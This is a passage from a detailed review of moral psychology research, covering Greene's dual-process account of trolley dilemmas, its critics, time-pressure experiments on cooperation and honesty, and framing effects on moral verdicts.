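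According to Kahane, Greene replied in personal communication that his theory was meant to make this more general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive judgments. Kahane answers that nobody had presented or understood it that way. He considers the general claim close to a truism, since it is hardly surprising that people have to think harder to reject what seems obvious to them. He also argues that it gives no support to utilitarianism.

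Kahane is right that the weaker claim can't support the conclusions Greene wanted to draw. But his group's results give only limited support to his alternative, that counterintuitive judgments generally involve deliberation. Participants found counterintuitive judgments harder than intuitive ones, and a brain region associated with emotional conflict and guilt was more active when they made them. However, they didn't take longer to make them, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was no more active, even in the comparison closest to Greene's 2004 study.

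The classification was also rough, because even if people in general were evenly split on a dilemma, 13 or more of 18 people would agree about 10% of the time, and the researchers would wrongly count one answer as intuitive. Lying and killing also differ in seriousness, so the new dilemmas remove one difference but introduce others.

The strongest part of Kahane's argument against the corrective model is that the evidence may not generalise. Greene's theory is about moral judgment as a whole, but nearly all the evidence comes from cases in which someone harms one person to save several. Kahane calls the claim about such cases the "modest" model and the general claim the "grand" one. Even if deliberation makes people more willing to push the man, it might make them less willing to lie or more willing to keep a costly promise.

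### The same stories in many countries

Greene proposed that people object most when someone uses personal force to harm a victim on purpose. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested whether this holds across 45 countries in three cultural clusters, Eastern, Southern and Western.

Personal force lowered approval in every cluster, so people's dislike of pushing is not limited to Western students. The evidence that personal force matters more when the harm is intended was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where it depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Greene's proposal that force and intention interact is therefore less well supported than his claim about force alone.

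Awad and colleagues found that people in Eastern countries approved of sacrifices less often than people in Western ones. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between a country's collectivism and its verdicts, which weakens one obvious explanation for the difference. Awad and colleagues also suggested that people everywhere rank the dilemmas in the same order because of basic features of human thinking rather than cultural norms. Jiang and Harvey object that they gave no evidence for this. The objection seems fair, since norms against direct violence are also very widespread and might explain the shared order.

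Testing people in many countries greatly improves the sample of participants but does little to improve the sample of dilemmas. A study of trolley dilemmas in 45 countries is strong evidence about how people judge trolley dilemmas, but it doesn't show whether personal force matters as much in medicine, war or ordinary family life.

### Do hypothetical answers predict what people do?

All these dilemmas are imaginary, so people's answers may not show how they would behave. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* with the mouse experiment that Quinlan and Cohen discuss. People were about half as likely to let the five mice get the shock in the laboratory as when the choice was hypothetical.

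In the first part of the study, Belgian students rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online and filled in personality questionnaires. A week or two later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time. Each had 20 seconds to decide whether to redirect the shock to a single mouse. They didn't know the shock was fake. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas and then read a description of the mouse dilemma.

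People who approved of more sacrifices in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would redirect the shock, but they were not significantly more likely to redirect it in the laboratory. Enjoying hard thinking and scoring high on psychopathy, which often go with utilitarian answers, did not predict the real choice either. The hypothetical answers did predict how quickly people acted, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are useful for studying how people think about moral questions but have little value for predicting behaviour.

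Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt objected that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not show that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept this, but reply that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference between the groups. Each side also calculated how strongly the data favoured its own view, and Bostyn and Roets grant that neither calculation settles the matter.

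The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 16% of the laboratory group, about 31 people, let the five mice get the shock, which leaves little variation to predict. The students who read about the mice had rated the ten dilemmas immediately beforehand and may have tried to be consistent, while the laboratory group had a week or more to forget their answers. The real choice was also a single decision about mice, which is a poor measure of a person's general willingness to sacrifice one to save several.

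Dillon Plunkett and Greene replied differently, combining participants' ratings of the two options into one score, and found a borderline link between that score and the real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that combining the ratings loses information and rests on assumptions that the data contradict. Plunkett and Greene argue more persuasively that researchers designed trolley dilemmas mainly to find out why the same people judge two cases differently, so the dilemmas can be useful for this even if they don't predict who will do what.

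Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defend hypothetical dilemmas in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, arguing that few people ever face such choices but everyone judges others who do.

Other experimenters have used stakes that are easier to arrange, such as donations of meals to children. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019) that they had already compared real and imaginary versions of such choices. Bostyn and Roets think these choices are quite different from the one about the mice, because the children gained meals whatever participants decided and the consequences were weeks and continents away, while the harm to the mice would have been immediate and visible. Real stakes don't always make people kinder. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more willing to hurt someone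 for money when the money and the pain were real than when they imagined the same choice.

The mouse study raises a problem for Greene's argument, which relies partly on the finding that people who enjoy thinking hard approve of more sacrifices. The study found this link in hypothetical dilemmas (a correlation of 0.23), but no detectable link in the laboratory. It is too small to show that the link disappears when the stakes are real. It also can't show whether deliberation changes real choices, because everyone in the laboratory had the same 20 seconds to decide.

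## Cooperation, generosity and honesty under time pressure

Economic games can show whether deliberation changes what people do. Players keep the money they win, so generosity costs them money. Experimenters can hurry some players and make others wait. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that hurried players were more generous, and argued that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they think. Later evidence suggests the effect is about one percentage point, and it may be zero.

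### A game that rewards keeping the money

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In the version that Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Registered Replication Report*, each of four strangers gets $4 and decides privately how much to put into a common project. The experimenters double the money in the project and divide it equally among the four, whatever each put in. The table shows what one player earns.

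| The other three players | She keeps her $4 | She contributes her $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute everything | $10 | $8 |
| Contribute nothing | $4 | $2 |

Keeping the money earns her $2 more in both rows. Each dollar she contributes turns into two, but only 50 cents of that comes back to her, so she loses 50 cents and the other three gain 50 cents each. But if all four reason this way, they end up with $4 each instead of the $8 they could have had.

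People play this "one-shot" game once and anonymously, so nobody can later reward a generous player or punish a selfish one. On average, people still contribute about half of their money. Some experimenters instead use the prisoner's dilemma, a similar game in which two players usually choose only whether to cooperate.

### Why intuition might favour cooperation

Rand's explanation is the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life, people deal with the same neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, and those who cheat get a bad reputation. Cooperating is therefore usually in people's interest, and those who have benefited from it form a habit of cooperating. In a one-shot game the habit costs them money, and if they stop to think, they notice this and keep more for themselves. People who have learned that cooperation doesn't benefit them are selfish by intuition, and thinking gives them no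 reason to change.

Suppose that 60 of 100 players have a cooperative intuition and 40 have a selfish one. If everyone acts on intuition, 60 contribute. If half of each group deliberates, only 30 contribute, because deliberation always favours the choice that pays best and so never makes a selfish player cooperate. Hurrying people should therefore raise the average contribution, or leave it unchanged if few of them have cooperative intuitions.

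The hypothesis also predicts when deliberation will make no difference. Rand calls cooperation "pure" when keeping the money always pays better, and "strategic" when cooperating may pay, for example because the other player can respond. Deliberation should lower pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation, because someone who thinks carefully about a strategic case may see that cooperating is in her interest. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) reported results that fit this prediction.

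Greene co-wrote the 2012 paper, but deliberation plays a different role in it than in his account of moral dilemmas. Deliberation is supposed to favour the larger number of people in the footbridge case, but the player's own interest, at the group's expense, in the public goods game. The two claims are compatible if deliberation helps people get whatever they want, since the person on the footbridge has no money at stake. But then deliberation would not make people more utilitarian in general, because a utilitarian would normally contribute everything in the public goods game.

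### The first experiments and the first failures

Rand, Greene and Nowak ran ten studies and found that people who decided faster contributed more. To test whether speed was the cause, they told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10, in one experiment online and another with students in a laboratory. They also asked people to write about a time when following their gut feeling, or thinking carefully, had led to a good decision. In the laboratory, the hurried players contributed 15.3 percentage points more than the delayed ones.

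That figure leaves out about half of the hurried players because they broke the time limit. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 49.4% of their money and the delayed group 40.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 19.0).

In a 2013 reply in *Nature*, Tinghög and colleagues objected to the exclusion. With everyone included, neither of the two time-pressure experiments by Rand's group showed a significant effect on its own. Tinghög and colleagues also ran five experiments, with about 2,400 people in total, and found no effect of time pressure. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, also reported experiments that found no effect. Rand's group answered that their two experiments did show a significant effect when combined, even with everyone included. Rand later estimated this effect at 6.0 points, with an interval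 from 1.1 to 10.9.

Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies with 17,647 people. He found 17.3% more pure cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, and no significant difference in strategic cooperation, as the hypothesis predicts. The 17.3% is a relative increase, equal to about 6 percentage points, or about 4 when the analysis includes people who didn't follow the instructions. For time pressure alone, the difference was only 1.3 points with everyone included, so most of the support came from other techniques.

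The results also differed by laboratory. Rand's meta-analysis included 27 studies of time limits. His own laboratory had run 15 of them, with 5,831 people, and together these showed a significant increase in cooperation under time pressure with everyone included. Researchers outside his group had run the other 12, and none of these found that time pressure raised cooperation. His group may have been better at running such experiments or have recruited different people, but the pattern made a large independent test very desirable.

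### Twenty-one laboratories repeat the experiment

Bouwmeester and colleagues organised that test, a registered replication of the 2012 laboratory experiment. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries followed the same preregistered plan and tested 3,596 participants, mostly students. Rand helped write the plan and supplied his original materials.

| Players in the analysis | Number | Hurried players' contributions minus delayed players' |
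|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.4 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 2,276 | +10.4 |
| Only those who understood the game | 2,304 | −0.6 |
| Only those new to such games | 2,000 | −2.2 |
| Only those who met all three conditions | 792 | +12.3 |

With everyone included, the 95% interval ran from −2.6 to 1.9 points, and the results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce. But when the researchers left out people who broke the time limits, as the 2012 paper had, the effect reappeared. Only 34% of the hurried players had answered in time, whereas 93% of the delayed players had waited as instructed. Each side could say that the replication supported it, and they then disagreed about whether to count the late players.

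### How leaving out late players can create an effect

Experimenters assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike apart from the treatment. Removing people from one group for being slow makes the groups differ in other ways too. Suppose that 40% of people decide quickly and contribute 65% of their money on average, while the other 60% decide slowly and contribute 45%, and that deadlines have no effect on what anyone gives. Both groups then contribute 53% on average. But if the experimenters drop the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 65%, and the deadline appears to raise contributions by 12 points.

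Slow players could give less without being selfish by nature. In 2015 Anthony Evans, Kyle Dillon and Rand himself argued that the speed of a choice in these games reflects how torn a person feels rather than whether she relies on intuition. They found that players who gave everything or nothing decided faster than those who gave something in between. The same year, Ian Krajbich and colleagues showed that they could reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness by changing the amounts of money at stake. Generous people were faster than selfish people when the amounts made generosity the easy choice and slower when they made selfishness easy, as evidence-accumulation models predict.

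The replication data fit this account. At the University of Nottingham, contributions on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 47 points among the hurried players who met the deadline, compared with 39 for the whole hurried group. The largest possible value is about 50, so nearly all of those who met the deadline must have given almost everything or almost nothing.

In every laboratory, the hurried players who answered in time gave more on average than the hurried group as a whole. The gap was about 2 points in the four laboratories where the hurried group contributed least and about 13 points in the four where it contributed most. Where most people are inclined to give, those who find the choice easy enough to answer in time are mostly givers.

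The social heuristics hypothesis could explain the same pattern if people in some places have more cooperative intuitions. Time pressure should then have had a larger effect where people were more trusting. With all participants included, the effect was slightly smaller in the laboratories with more trusting participants, although the relationship was not statistically significant.

### Rand's case for leaving them out

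Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, argued that including players who missed the deadline hides a real effect. If two-thirds of the time-pressure group ignored the deadline and behaved as usual, the average effect across the group would be only a third of the effect on those who met it. The upper end of the interval, 1.86 points, would then be compatible with a true effect of up to 5.45 points (1.86 / 0.341).

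This is a fair warning about what the replication can rule out, but the same calculation counts against the figure of 10.4 points, which is nearly twice the largest effect it allows. At the University of Copenhagen, the hurried group also took 13 seconds on average and the delayed group 27, so many people who missed the deadline had still hurried. If hurrying makes people generous, some of these late players should have been more generous too.

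Rand also suggests that the deadline made the late players less generous, which would cancel out its effect on the others. The replication added a clock that counted down to zero, but people could still choose after it ran out. Some may have thought their answer no longer mattered and clicked at random, or been confused or annoyed. To cancel out a real effect of 10.4 points, the late players would have had to give about 6 points less than they otherwise would. That is possible, but Rand thought of it after seeing the results, and he had proposed the clock himself.

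Rand also tested whether people who met the deadline differed in ways that would make them more generous. They were more often men and spent less time on the instructions, but neither difference was associated with giving more. When he adjusted for all the traits the laboratories measured, including trust and experience with such games, the effect among people who kept to the time limits was 11.8 points, slightly larger than before. He grants that unmeasured traits could still matter. One of these is how easy a player finds the choice, and the evidence on decision conflict suggests that it is the important one.

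Rand's last test compared laboratories. If leaving out late players only makes a real effect easier to see, it should increase the estimate most in the laboratories where the effect was already largest with everyone included. Rand found a weak correlation of this kind (0.36 across the 21 laboratories). When he deliberately created a bias, by removing ungenerous people from the hurried group and generous people from the delayed one, the correlation was negative (−0.56). But any bias from removing slow people might not behave like the one he created, and the positive correlation was only borderline significant.

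### Players who misunderstand the game

Many players misunderstand the payoffs, although they are simple on paper. In the replication, 36% failed at least one of two questions, which asked how much to contribute to earn the most for oneself and for the group. A player who thinks that contributing will earn her the most will contribute out of self-interest. If a delay gives her time to discover her mistake, she will give less, and the experimenter will think that deliberation made her selfish.

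Misunderstanding the game could also hide a real effect, since deliberation can make people selfish only if they know that selfishness earns them more money. There was no sign of this in the replication, where the effect was still about zero among players who understood the game.

Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) tried to fix both this problem and the missed deadlines in *Is intuition really cooperative?* They recruited 935 British adults online, let them practise with the on-screen slider, and told them that anyone who broke the time limit would earn nothing extra from the game. As a result, 90% of the hurried players answered in time and 93% of the delayed players waited, so including the rest in the analysis made little difference.

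The experimenters also varied the instructions. Some players read the short text from 2012, others read a longer text with formulas and worked calculations, and others got the short text with an on-screen calculator in place of the examples.

| Instructions | Understood the game | Hurried players' contributions minus delayed players' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 43% | +7.4 points | −0.2 to 15.1 |
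| Long | 32% | −0.5 | −7.9 to 7.0 |
| Short, with calculator | 51% | +4.8 | −2.8 to 12.3 |

Isler and colleagues had expected the long text to make everyone reflect, so that a deadline would no longer matter. They conclude that their study is the first independent evidence from time pressure that cooperation is intuitive. The result with the short text was significant on their test, which compares the ranks of people's contributions, but the interval for the average difference just includes zero. They asked the questions about the game under time limits, and hurried people understood it about as well as delayed people did, so misunderstanding probably didn't create the effect.

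This is the best evidence for the hypothesis from outside Rand's group, but it is not strong. The three differences in the table are statistically compatible with one another and average about 4 points, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 8.3. Each set of instructions had only about 310 players, which is too few to measure an effect of a few points. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) reports another experiment that found no effect of time pressure, even among people who understood the game.

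Better deadlines also don't guarantee that hurried players are acting on intuition. The time limit usually begins only after people have finished the instructions, so they can think about the game for as long as they like beforehand, as Capraro points out in the review *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019, final version 2024). In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) put the instructions and the decision on one screen and gave people very little time for both, and cooperation fell. People's very first impulse may be selfish, or they may not have had time to understand what they were choosing.

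### What 82 experiments add up to

A 2020 meta-analysis combined 82 experiments on one-shot cooperation, with about 29,000 people, and included participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points, which was statistically significant but only about half the comparable figure from Rand's 2016 review.

Nearly all of the average effect came from six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. These instructions raised cooperation by about 15 points. The other 76 experiments averaged an increase of 1.0 point (*p* = 0.076), and the time-pressure experiments among them averaged 0.6. Leaving out the six also cut the share of variation between studies that chance could not explain from 62% to about 20%.

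The instruction to use emotion may work because it suggests to players that the experimenter wants them to be nice, which a deadline does not. Possibly, too, only instructions about emotion make people rely on intuition. But Isler and Yilmaz found that time pressure and cognitive load also lowered scores on reasoning problems, and the social heuristics hypothesis gives no reason to expect only one technique to work.

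The 2012 paper also included an experiment that asked people to remember a good intuitive decision. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated it with 2,100 people and reported in 2018 that the request had no significant effect. The average effect across the preregistered experiments in the 2020 meta-analysis was 0.8 points.

In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, Rand (2019) pooled 91 experiments on pure cooperation and responded to an early draft of the 2020 meta-analysis. He objected that the draft's main analysis left out games in which one player moves after another, and that poor designs explain many of the null results. In the 2020 meta-analysis, adding these games left the estimate without the emotion experiments at about one point, and experiments in which more people followed the instructions did not produce reliably larger effects.

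The meta-analysis estimates that a single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, far more than took part in any of the experiments it covers. Even if the effect is real, it would be of little use for predicting what a person will do.

### Do selfish people have to think first?

All these experiments compare groups, but Bago and colleagues used the two-response method, which asks each person to choose quickly under a memory load and then again with time to think. Across seven studies of economic games, most people whose final choice was selfish had made that choice from the start, and the same was true of most people whose final choice was generous.

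This counts against any theory in which people reach one of the two choices mainly by correcting an impulse towards the other. It conflicts less with Rand's hypothesis, which allows that some people have selfish intuitions. But the hypothesis also implies that people with generous intuitions should tend to become selfish once they have time to think, and most of them did not. Generous players in the public goods game may already know that they could earn more by keeping their money, and choose to give anyway. Isler and colleagues found that even their delayed players contributed more than half.

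### Giving to a stranger

People may cooperate partly because they expect others to cooperate too. The dictator game removes this motive. One player gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Giving always costs the player money, so if the social heuristics hypothesis is right and people have generous intuitions, deliberation should make them less generous.

Rand, Brescoll and colleagues argued in *Social heuristics and social roles* (2016) that women are more likely than men to have generous intuitions. People expect women to be generous and punish them more than men when they are not, so women learn that generosity is in their interest. In 22 experiments, encouraging intuition made women, but not men, give more. The theory predicts no sex difference in games of cooperation, and in 31 studies of such games with 13,447 people, encouraging intuition had a similar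 effect on both sexes.

A later meta-analysis by Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens found that encouraging intuition had no effect on how much women gave and made men give less. Both analyses found that intuition makes women more generous relative to men, but only the earlier one found that it makes anyone more generous than they would otherwise be. Tinghög and colleagues found no effect of time pressure or cognitive load on gifts to charity, which adds to the doubts that intuition increases generosity.

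### Lying for money

Experimenters study honesty by letting people earn more if they lie. A participant might roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers paying more. Nobody can tell whether she lied, but if a group reports far more sixes than chance would produce, some of its members must have lied.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) combined 73 results on how many people lie (12,711 people) and 50 on how much they lie (6,473 people). When the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, encouraging intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.5, enough to raise the share of liars from 50% to 59%, and made the lies bigger (*g* = 0.26). Encouraging intuition had no significant effect when the money came from another participant.

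Köbis and colleagues suggest that when cheating would hurt a real victim, the intuition to take the money conflicts with the intuition not to hurt anyone, and the two may cancel out. This resembles De Neys's account of moral dilemmas. But far fewer experiments used a concrete victim, so the lack of a significant effect in those experiments may partly reflect a shortage of data. Results also varied a great deal between studies. To show that the victim matters, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to a chance to cheat either a budget or a person, and hurry half of each group.

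If the honesty results hold up, people under time pressure are more likely to cheat an impersonal institution but no more likely to cheat a person. Intuition would then not reliably lead to decent behavior, which would not fit a simple contrast between kind intuition and selfish deliberation.

### Self-preservation as an alternative

Capraro's synthesis covers cooperation, altruism, honesty, moral dilemmas, and people's willingness to reward or punish others. He proposes that intuition favours habits of self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they risk being harmed themselves), and dislike ending up with less than others.

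The proposal connects findings that otherwise look unrelated. A reluctance to harm others fits the small tendency of hurried or distracted people to reject sacrifices in moral dilemmas, and it would explain why intuition increases lying only when the lie hurts nobody in particular. A dislike of having less than others gives people a reason not to contribute in the public goods game, because a player who contributes her $4 when nobody else contributes ends up with $2 while the others each have $6.

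But Capraro inferred these habits from a pattern in the averages, so the same averages can't test them. The averages also depend on experiments with the problems described above, including instructions that hint at an answer and deadlines that many people miss. A fair test would need a new prediction. For example, if people hold back in the public goods game because they are afraid of ending up with less than the others, hurrying them should change their contributions less when the experimenter promises that nobody will end up with less.

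## Does deliberation make moral judgments more accurate?

If deliberation makes three more people in a hundred approve of a sacrifice, or makes players in an economic game one point less generous, that doesn't show whether it improved their judgment. To find out, researchers need a standard for what counts as a better moral judgment, and people who disagree about morality will often disagree about the standard. But some standards don't depend on a complete moral theory, and experimenters have tested people against a few of them.

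### What "accurate" could mean

| Standard | How experimenters can test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from factual and inferential error | Check whether people understand the case and can tell good arguments from bad ones | People can get the facts and logic right and still have bad values |
| Stability | Change only the wording or the order of the cases | People can be consistently wrong |
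| Agreement with one's own considered view | Compare a quick answer with the same person's answer after careful thought | Deliberation sets the standard, so it cannot fail the test |
| Agreement with other people or experts | Compare answers with those of a majority or of philosophers | Majorities can be wrong, and experts disagree |
| Truth on a given moral theory | Count the verdicts that the theory endorses | Anyone who rejects the theory will reject the score |

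If someone refuses to divert the trolley because she thinks there is only one person on the main track, then on almost any moral theory, correcting her improves her judgment. Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning problems come closest to testing whether deliberation removes errors of this sort. Hurrying people lowered their scores, but making people wait did not raise their scores.

Using stability to test moral judgments requires only a weak moral assumption. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, examines whether people's judgments respond only to factors they would endorse as morally relevant. Utilitarians and their opponents agree that the order in which someone reads two stories is not morally relevant.

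A person's own considered view is a more awkward standard because it can make deliberation correct by definition. In the two-response study by Bago and De Neys, about 84% of first answers matched the answer the same person gave after deliberating. Counting the final answer as correct would make intuition right about 84% of the time and deliberation right every time. A fairer test would ask everyone again some weeks later, after they had heard the best arguments on both sides, and compare that answer with both earlier ones.

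Agreement with others is little help in measuring accuracy where people are divided, as the visitors Awad and colleagues surveyed were over the footbridge case. It is easy to score judgments against a given moral theory, but we learn nothing new by doing so. The three extra approvals per hundred that Rehren's average implies are corrections if utilitarianism is true, and new mistakes if it is always wrong to kill one person to save five.

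### Greene's case against trusting the aversion

Greene believes that psychology can help people decide which of their verdicts to trust. In a 2013 talk, he compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Intuitions are like the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and explicit reasoning is like the manual mode, which is slow but can handle anything.

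Dale and Gawronski set out Greene's two arguments step by step. The premises of the direct argument are that people's verdicts on trolley cases depend heavily on whether the agent uses personal force, and that personal force is morally irrelevant. The conclusion is that these verdicts are at least somewhat unreliable.

Greene's argument doesn't show which verdicts are mistaken, so its conclusion is modest. People may be too sensitive to force in the footbridge case, or not sensitive enough to the killing in the switch case, and Greene raises both possibilities. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the footbridge case, eventually concluded that the bystander isn't permitted to divert the trolley either. Someone who agrees with her can accept both of Greene's premises and conclude that the utilitarian verdict on the switch case is the mistaken one.

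Greene had earlier accepted a stronger version, in which deontological intuitions carry no weight because the emotions behind them respond to irrelevant factors. Richard Dean replied that many deontological judgments, such as that we should keep promises and not shoplift, probably don't come from an alarmed reaction to violence, so evidence about how people react to pushing someone off a bridge can't discredit them.

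Greene's indirect argument is meant to show which moral judgments to trust. Intuitions work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when none of the three has trained people enough, and says they should then trust explicit reasoning more than intuition. He counts the trolley cases as unfamiliar, along with climate change, global poverty and terrorism. Since he thinks utilitarian judgments come from explicit reasoning and deontological ones from emotional intuition, he concludes that people should trust their utilitarian judgments more when they face such problems. This argument is the main support for his claim that psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism.

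### Replies to Greene

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that Greene's reasoning doesn't depend on the neuroscience. The judgment that personal force is morally irrelevant discredits the footbridge verdict, and people reach that judgment by thinking about cases, as moral philosophers have always done. Berker is right that no brain scan could establish it. But psychology does supply the direct argument's other premise, that personal force influences the verdict. Someone who refuses to push the man may sincerely believe that she objects to using him as a means, and only an experiment that varies force separately can show her that force is affecting her too.

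The indirect argument has a problem, because the feature of the footbridge case that triggers the intuition is familiar even though the case as a whole is not. Few people have pushed a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but nearly everyone has experience of shoving and what it does to people. Cushman argues that people learn the aversion from this kind of experience, an explanation Greene finds compelling. Greene can answer that this experience covers only ordinary shoves, which save nobody. That is true, but the dispute is then about whether saving five lives changes what the shove means morally, and the unfamiliarity of the case does not settle that.

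Unfamiliarity also makes explicit reasoning less reliable. Cost–benefit reasoning looks trustworthy in the trolley cases because the outcomes are certain. Policymakers have no such certainty about climate change or terrorism, and people with little experience of a problem are likely to predict the consequences of their actions badly. They might do better to follow a rule that has worked in many other cases, which is a reason many utilitarians themselves give for following rules.

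Dale and Gawronski dispute the premise that utilitarian judgments come from reasoning and deontological judgments from emotion. This is the premise that the experiments have weakened most. If both kinds of judgment come to mind quickly, advice to trust deliberation doesn't favour either. Greene could restate the argument in the terms he adopted in 2023, by advising people to trust an explicit understanding of costs and benefits over a feeling. But people can have that understanding immediately, so this advice would give them no reason to think for longer.

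Kahane doubts that people who approve of the sacrifice are reasoning as utilitarians. They may only see a reason to reduce harm, and think that pushing is permissible but not required. If so, the verdicts that Greene wants people to trust are not utilitarian ones. Kahane predicts that very few of these people would push the man to save just two others, though a utilitarian should, and experimenters could easily test this.

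Kahane also points out that drawing conclusions about philosophical theories from these verdicts is a further, highly speculative step. A utilitarian philosopher may have reached her theory by reasoning, but that reasoning had to start from some view about what matters. If she relied on an intuition that only well-being matters, a general distrust of intuitions in strange cases would count against her theory too.

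### Deliberate answers are not correct because they are deliberate

Popular accounts of fast and slow thinking encourage a cruder argument than Greene's, and De Neys rejects both of its premises. In his reconstruction, the argument is that deliberate thinking gives correct answers and utilitarian judgments come from deliberate thinking, so utilitarian judgments are correct. He calls the first premise a fallacy.

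The fallacy comes from generalising too far from puzzles like the bat and ball, which psychologists used to develop dual-process theories. They had designed these puzzles so that the tempting answer was wrong, which is why people who deliberate do better on them. Other puzzles can favour people who deliberate less.

De Neys cites an experiment by Sian Beilock and Marci DeCaro, who asked people questions such as whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. People can work through the steps, or notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. This shortcut sometimes fails, as it would for (32 − 6) / 4. But on tests where the shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower scores for cognitive capacity did better, because those with higher scores tended to calculate step by step and sometimes made mistakes.

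Deliberation could similarly make judgments about moral dilemmas less accurate. A person who thinks for a long time about the footbridge dilemma might invent a far-fetched consequence, or abandon a sound conviction because she cannot find words to defend it. The definition of deliberation doesn't rule this out, but whether it happens often is an empirical question.

Greene's readers may commit the fallacy more often than Greene does. He recommends explicit reasoning only for unfamiliar problems, and he agrees that good moral judgment needs both kinds of thinking. De Neys says that psychology can't support any normative conclusions, which seems too strong. If a person learns that different wording of the question would have reversed her verdict, she has a reason to doubt it, although she doesn't yet know which verdict is right.

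### How much does wording change moral verdicts?

The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. Some participants read that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The outcomes are the same in both descriptions, but 72% of those who read about people saved preferred the first programme, compared with 22% of those who read about people dying.

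The 50-point gap means that at least half of people would have answered differently if they had read the other version. If one programme is morally better, each of these people gives the wrong answer under one of the two wordings, so at least a quarter of all the answers were wrong, whichever programme is better. The calculation doesn't apply to people who consider the programmes equally good, since they can choose either without making a mistake.

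McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. Among experiments that gave each person only one version, the average effect was *d* = 0.50 (interval 0.44 to 0.57), where *d* is nearly the same measure as *g*. That corresponds roughly to 61% of people choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other.

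This average is probably too high, because small studies with small effects were missing and suspiciously many results fell just inside the threshold for statistical significance. The trim-and-fill method, which Rehren also used, added 93 hypothetical studies and reduced the average to 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28), or about 55% against 45%. Even the corrected figure is more than three times Rehren's uncorrected average for deliberation. On this evidence, the way a choice is described matters more than whether the person choosing has time to think about it.

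However, the average covers a narrow range of cases. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of story, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used a modified version, such as another catastrophe or a different number of victims. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for all other stories. Since the modified versions produced effects of about the same size as the original, a rough calculation puts the average for the remaining 36 results at around 0.3, before correcting for missing studies. Framing therefore probably affects most moral judgments less than it affects judgments about the disease problem.

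Some critics deny that the two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it is sensible to prefer the first programme in one version and the gamble in the other. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that framing effects could disappear when experimenters described the problems more fully, which suggests that some people were filling gaps in the description rather than reacting to its tone.

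The evidence for other irrelevant factors is mixed. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds real but inconsistent effects of the order in which people read cases, and no convincing evidence that a bad smell or clean hands change their verdicts. The way experimenters ask for a judgment may matter more. In six studies with 719 people in total, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's judgments of which of two actions is more moral can reverse when experimenters switch between methods of asking that should be equivalent.

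McDonald and colleagues conclude that people can't rely on moral intuitions alone and need to support them by inference. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because the experiments measured how much verdicts vary but didn't test whether reasoning makes them vary less. Most participants could also take as long as they liked, so some of the unstable verdicts may have come from deliberation.

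### Philosophers who were told to reflect

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman have tested philosophers, who should be the hardest people to sway. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers as much as it affected other people. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and told half of them to reflect.

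The researchers told participants in the reflection group that they wanted considered responses. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after each case before the question appeared, and the researchers asked them to think of arguments for and against the action, variants of the case, and other ways to describe it. They could then take as long as they wanted to answer. The control group received no special instructions.

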